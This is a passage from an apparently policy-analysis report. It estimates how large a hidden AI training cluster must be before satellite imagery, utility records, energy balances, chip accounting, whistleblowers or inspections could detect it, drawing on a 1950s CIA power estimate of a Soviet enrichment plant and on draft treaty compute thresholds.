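| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but a hidden site remains possible |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly detectable | A hidden site remains possible |
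| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or hotel | Much harder to detect | Harder still |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | No distinguishing feature | No distinguishing feature |

A 10 MW cluster can fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square meters, so its cooling plant stands out. In the US, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A tower alone would still be a poor test, since 3% of a million small buildings is 30,000. The analyst has to look for tall cooling arrays on the ground, which differ from the small rooftop units on some shops and offices.

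These sizes will change as chips improve. With Nvidia's Rubin chips, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need only about 3 MW. The smallest cluster a verifier can find is therefore more stable when stated in megawatts.

The 10 MW floor comes mainly from one experiment. In 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published software that tries to recognize data centers in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. With only four sites, software that could find half of all small data centers would still miss every one about 6% of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true floor could be well below 10 MW.

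Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many large sites Clymer tested, or how often the software mistook some other building for a data center. The false-alarm rate matters in a national search because even one error per thousand buildings would produce 1,000 false alarms per million. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a single study cannot establish the smallest detectable site, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller ones.

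### Loads that resemble a cluster

A verifier with access to utility records could look for customers whose load is high and nearly constant. This would rule out most commercial buildings, which use much less electricity at night, but many other customers also run around the clock.

A training cluster's power use could resemble that of an ordinary data center. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023, with 70% confidence, that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW. They thought this was probably too low because it missed Chinese sites and some that companies run for themselves. The US Energy Information Administration identified 137 US cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, and large hospital and university campuses also have similar loads.

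A 1 MW cluster is also comparable in power use to hotels, supermarkets, cold stores and telephone exchanges. The United States alone has millions of customers comparable to a 100 kW cluster.

The evidence that would settle doubts about a site depends on what its owner says it is. A smelter or cement works needs raw materials and has very hot equipment. DataCentreNews UK reports that SatVu, a thermal-imaging company, plans to monitor blast furnaces and kilns from orbit. If that works, a verifier could check whether a supposed steel plant has a hot furnace.

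Cryptocurrency mines are harder to rule out, because they are also full of chips that run day and night. A fast meter might detect the power pulses of a training run, if the owner allowed the meter and had not smoothed the load. Ordinary data centers are the hardest to rule out, because their buildings, cooling and electricity supply can look the same as an AI cluster's. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data-center power was used for work other than AI. That share has probably fallen since, but a search based on power would still flag many sites that don't train AI.

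Combining images with power records would help detect clusters, because the records may show an odd load at a building that looks ordinary, and images may show odd cooling where the load is ordinary. Suppose that images miss 30% of clusters of a certain size and power records miss 50%. If the misses are unrelated, 15% of clusters would escape both. However, getting power records normally requires the utility's cooperation, which a rival state could refuse.

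### Energy balance

A cluster might also share a site and a grid connection with a factory. A verifier could test for this with an energy balance, which subtracts the needs of the declared production from the supply:

unexplained power = power supplied − (declared output per hour × energy per unit of output)

A hypothetical aluminum smelter declares an output of 200,000 tonnes a year. At 14 MWh per tonne, it needs 2.8 million MWh a year, or an average of 320 MW. If the meter shows 330 MW, the unexplained 10 MW is enough IT power for about 4,600 GB200 chips.

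However, smelters differ in efficiency. If the verifier knows the energy per tonne only to within 5%, the smelter's needs are uncertain by 16 MW, and a 1% error in the meter adds another 3.3 MW. Combined, the error is:

√(16² + 3.3²) ≈ 16 MW

The unexplained power is therefore 10 MW, give or take 16 MW. The smelter may be a little inefficient, or the site may have a cluster of up to about 26 MW. A 100 MW cluster would stand out clearly. A 10 MW cluster would stand out too if the declared plant needed only 20 MW, because the same percentages would then give an error of about 1 MW.

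A better check would compare the smelter's energy use per tonne with its own past figures, since a plant's efficiency usually changes slowly. An extra 10 MW would appear as a sudden 3% rise. This would expose a cluster added later, but not one that was already running when the records began. The verifier would also need to check the declared output, and could use alumina delivery records to do so, since a smelter uses about two tonnes of alumina for each tonne of aluminum.

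### How the CIA measured a Soviet enrichment plant

US intelligence analysts tried the same kind of subtraction in the 1950s to estimate how much uranium the Soviet Union was enriching for weapons, since an enrichment plant's output was proportional to the electricity it used. Lowenhaupt recalls in *The Decryption of a Picture* that CIA economists estimated power generation and ordinary consumption in the Urals, and attributed the difference to the region's atomic sites. Meanwhile Charles Reeves, an engineer who had run power dispatching in Boston, traced the generators and lines that fed each site. Managers doubted that either method would work.

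In August 1958 Reeves showed Lowenhaupt a Soviet magazine photograph of the control room for the Urals grid. A board on the wall showed power stations, transmission lines and substations, but censors had covered the names and meters. Reeves recognized a hydroelectric station near Perm from the layout of its transmission lines, which he had seen in a trade journal, and identified the rest of the board from there. He used more than 100 Soviet newspaper and journal references, along with balloon photographs and reports from visitors and returned prisoners of war.

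An especially useful clue was the length of one power line, which a Soviet book said ran 102 miles from a power station to Sverdlovsk. Reeves measured 102 miles along the railroad and found that this led to Verkh Neyvinsk, where the enrichment plant was, instead of Sverdlovsk.

In April 1959, he estimated that the plant's supply was 1,000 MW, give or take 15%. A U-2 spy plane photographed the plant in July, and detailed study of the images showed that his estimate was about 10% too high. He had also estimated 150 MW, give or take 30%, for a plutonium site at Kyshtym, but cloud hid it from the U-2. A third site, near Nizhnyaya Tura, apparently used up to 100 MW for an unknown purpose. The Soviet Union turned out to be making and storing nuclear weapons there, which the power estimate could not have shown.

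This is a strong precedent for measuring a large site from scraps of public information, and the later check makes it more convincing than most estimates of its kind. It is a weaker precedent for finding a small site, because the analysts already knew or suspected where the atomic sites were, and the enrichment plant was enormous. The CIA's *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR* estimates the region's generating capacity at about 6,500 MW, so the plant's supply was about 15% of the total. A 10 MW cluster would be 0.15%. A 5% error in the regional total would be 325 MW, more than Kyshtym and Nizhnyaya Tura used together. The analysts avoided that problem by tracing individual power lines.

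Lowenhaupt didn't want to rely on electricity alone either. In the CIA's *Mission to Birch Woods*, he explains that he also expected aerial photographs to provide information on cooling water, new construction, and a plant's layout and size.

### How small a cluster could break an agreement?

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared specify a limit on the size of a training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is the strictest and would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban runs above 10^25. Miotti and colleagues would ban runs above 10^27 and require a license above 10^25, as would Aguirre. DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025 that took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, would exceed the strictest limit, while the loosest would allow a run about as large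 as GPT-6 Astra's.

The next table shows what each limit would mean for a site with GB200 chips running at 30% of their 8-bit peak. It includes a 10^26 row for comparison, although none of the four proposals sets its limit there.

| Size of run | Time needed with 10 MW of IT power | IT power for a six-month run | H100-equivalents for a six-month run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 40 hours | 0.09 MW | 110 |
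| 10^25 FLOP | 17 days | 0.9 MW | 1,100 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 168 days | 9 MW | 11,000 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 4.6 years | 93 MW | 110,000 |

The last column happens to nearly match the four sizes that Koopmanschap and Barten assessed. A search for large loads and cooling plants could therefore support a ban at 10^27 FLOP reasonably well, if the whole run takes place at one site. It would help little with a ban at 10^25 FLOP, because a site of about 1 MW could reach that threshold in six months. At 10^24 FLOP, the site would look like any one of millions of ordinary electricity customers.

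Some of the proposals also limit the speed of a cluster. Miotti and colleagues would ban clusters above 10^19 FLOP/s, and Aguirre would ban those above 10^20. At 8-bit precision, GB200 clusters at those limits would need about 4 MW and 43 MW. The draft treaty would allow no more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Six GB200s come close to that limit and need about 13 kW, roughly what 11 average American homes use. The treaty could not rely on power monitoring to find clusters that small, and it lists power as only one source of information, alongside supply-chain tracking, mandatory reporting, state intelligence, inspections and whistleblowers.

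The smallest site that matters is also likely to shrink. At recent rates of progress in algorithms and chips, the power needed to train a model of a given capability falls by a factor of about four each year. A model that takes 93 MW to train today would take 9 MW in about 20 months. The draft treaty's restrictions on AI research are partly meant to slow this decline.

### Off-grid, underground and scattered sites

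Utility records do not cover a site that generates all its own electricity, whatever its size. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that policies encouraging data centers to supply their own power may make such sites normal, so the lack of a grid connection would no longer be suspicious. The generators are still evidence, though: at Colossus 1, photographs of turbines revealed supply missing from the utility's records.

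Ordinary images would not show an underground site, but its heat would still have to escape somewhere. Sensors near a suspected site may also detect vibrations from compressors and fans. Koopmanschap and Barten regard these sensors as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search for sites, because someone has to place them nearby. The owner may also be able to suppress the vibrations.

Scattered sites are probably the most serious problem, if low-communication training works at large scale. Scher and Thiergart consider a cluster of 100,000 H100s split among 20 sites. Each site would have 5,000 chips and need about 6 MW, as much as roughly 5,500 American homes. They suggest a state could easily afford this arrangement even if splitting the run raised its cost by 30%. All 20 sites would be below the size at which Clymer's software has succeeded.

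Splitting a cluster gives the verifier more chances to find part of it. If each of 20 sites had a 10% chance of discovery, and the chances were independent, the verifier would find at least one 88% of the time. The real figure is likely lower, because the sites would share an owner and probably the same precautions. But one discovery could lead to the others through common suppliers or staff.

### What chip accounting can rule out

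None of these arrangements can create chips, so a verifier can also set a limit on hidden computing from the other direction:

most that an owner could hide = chips produced − chips located

Koopmanschap and Barten apply this to Epoch AI's sales data. They describe the data as counts of chips, but the units are H100-equivalents. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025 to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remaining 4.5 million is traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

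That limit is loose. A million H100-equivalents is about two thirds of the capacity of Colossus 2, and could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about 20 days. Even with GB200s, that much capacity would need more than 800 MW, which would be extremely hard to hide in one place. Chip accounting therefore limits the total, and physical searches limit how much could be at a single site. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't establish where it is, so the traced chips would still need checking.

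Estimates of smuggling show how uncertain the count is. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Publicly alleged cases account for only about 300,000 of these. The interval is wider than the million that Koopmanschap and Barten leave unaccounted for.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic about an agreement that both governments enforce well. In its Plan A scenario, the United States and China agree to regulate AI together. The group estimates, with 80% confidence, that a competent Chinese effort begun a year earlier could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. A reader quotes this figure in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*, which acknowledges that the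 team's intuitions differed and substantial uncertainty remains. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) similarly estimates that the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips. The largest sites would be easy to find, and chipmakers' customer records would lead to most of the rest.

Even accounting for 98.5% of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents might not be enough, because the missing 1.5%, about 300,000, could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about two months. To rule out such a run over six months, a verifier would have to account for all but about 0.5% of the world's computing, or all but about 0.005% for a run of 10^25 FLOP. No existing count is close to either level of accuracy.

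Trade records can sometimes reveal chip shipments much too small to find by their power use. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and mainland China. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, which would buy around 430 H100s at the draft treaty's price of about $31,000 each. That many chips would need about 0.6 MW and would be less than 0.1% of Epoch AI's central estimate of the number smuggled.

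Accounting should work much better for new chips, since only a few factories make them. If every new chip went straight to a monitored facility, the hidden stock could not grow. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a search for hidden sites would then be needed only when a country joined the agreement. Their analysis covers specialized AI chips but not the far more widespread consumer graphics cards.

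### Insiders and inspections

People who work on a hidden project know things about it that can't be learned from its power supply. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats satellite images as a supplement to six stronger layers of verification. Three of those layers depend on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and the work of intelligence agencies. They need no new technology, so states could introduce them quickly. It is unclear how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists four approaches to verification, including whistleblower protections and audits by people who have some access to the developer.

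Financial rewards may help overcome employees' loyalty. Wasil and colleagues cite the US securities regulator, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties their information leads to. Three people who reported that Merrill Lynch was misusing customers' funds received $83 million. A worker at a secret state project would face much greater danger than a bank employee and might have no way to contact the verifier. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest regular in-person interviews, which would give every employee a chance to talk.

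Inspections are the most direct way to settle doubts about what a site uses its power for, because an inspector can look inside the racks. The main constraint is the number of candidate sites. Scher and Thiergart note that there are hundreds or thousands of data centers above about 5 MW, and that some run classified government networks, which a state would be reluctant to open to inspectors. A verifier allowed 50 inspections a year could not visit 1,000 sites with large, constant loads, but it could start with those whose power exceeds the needs of their declared work or whose cooling doesn't suit it.

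The owner of a site with an unexplained 10 MW load might refuse to let inspectors in. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that an agreement could make refusal a violation in itself, and that other states could presume the owner was hiding something more serious, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. The verifier would then not need to prove from outside that the load was a training cluster.
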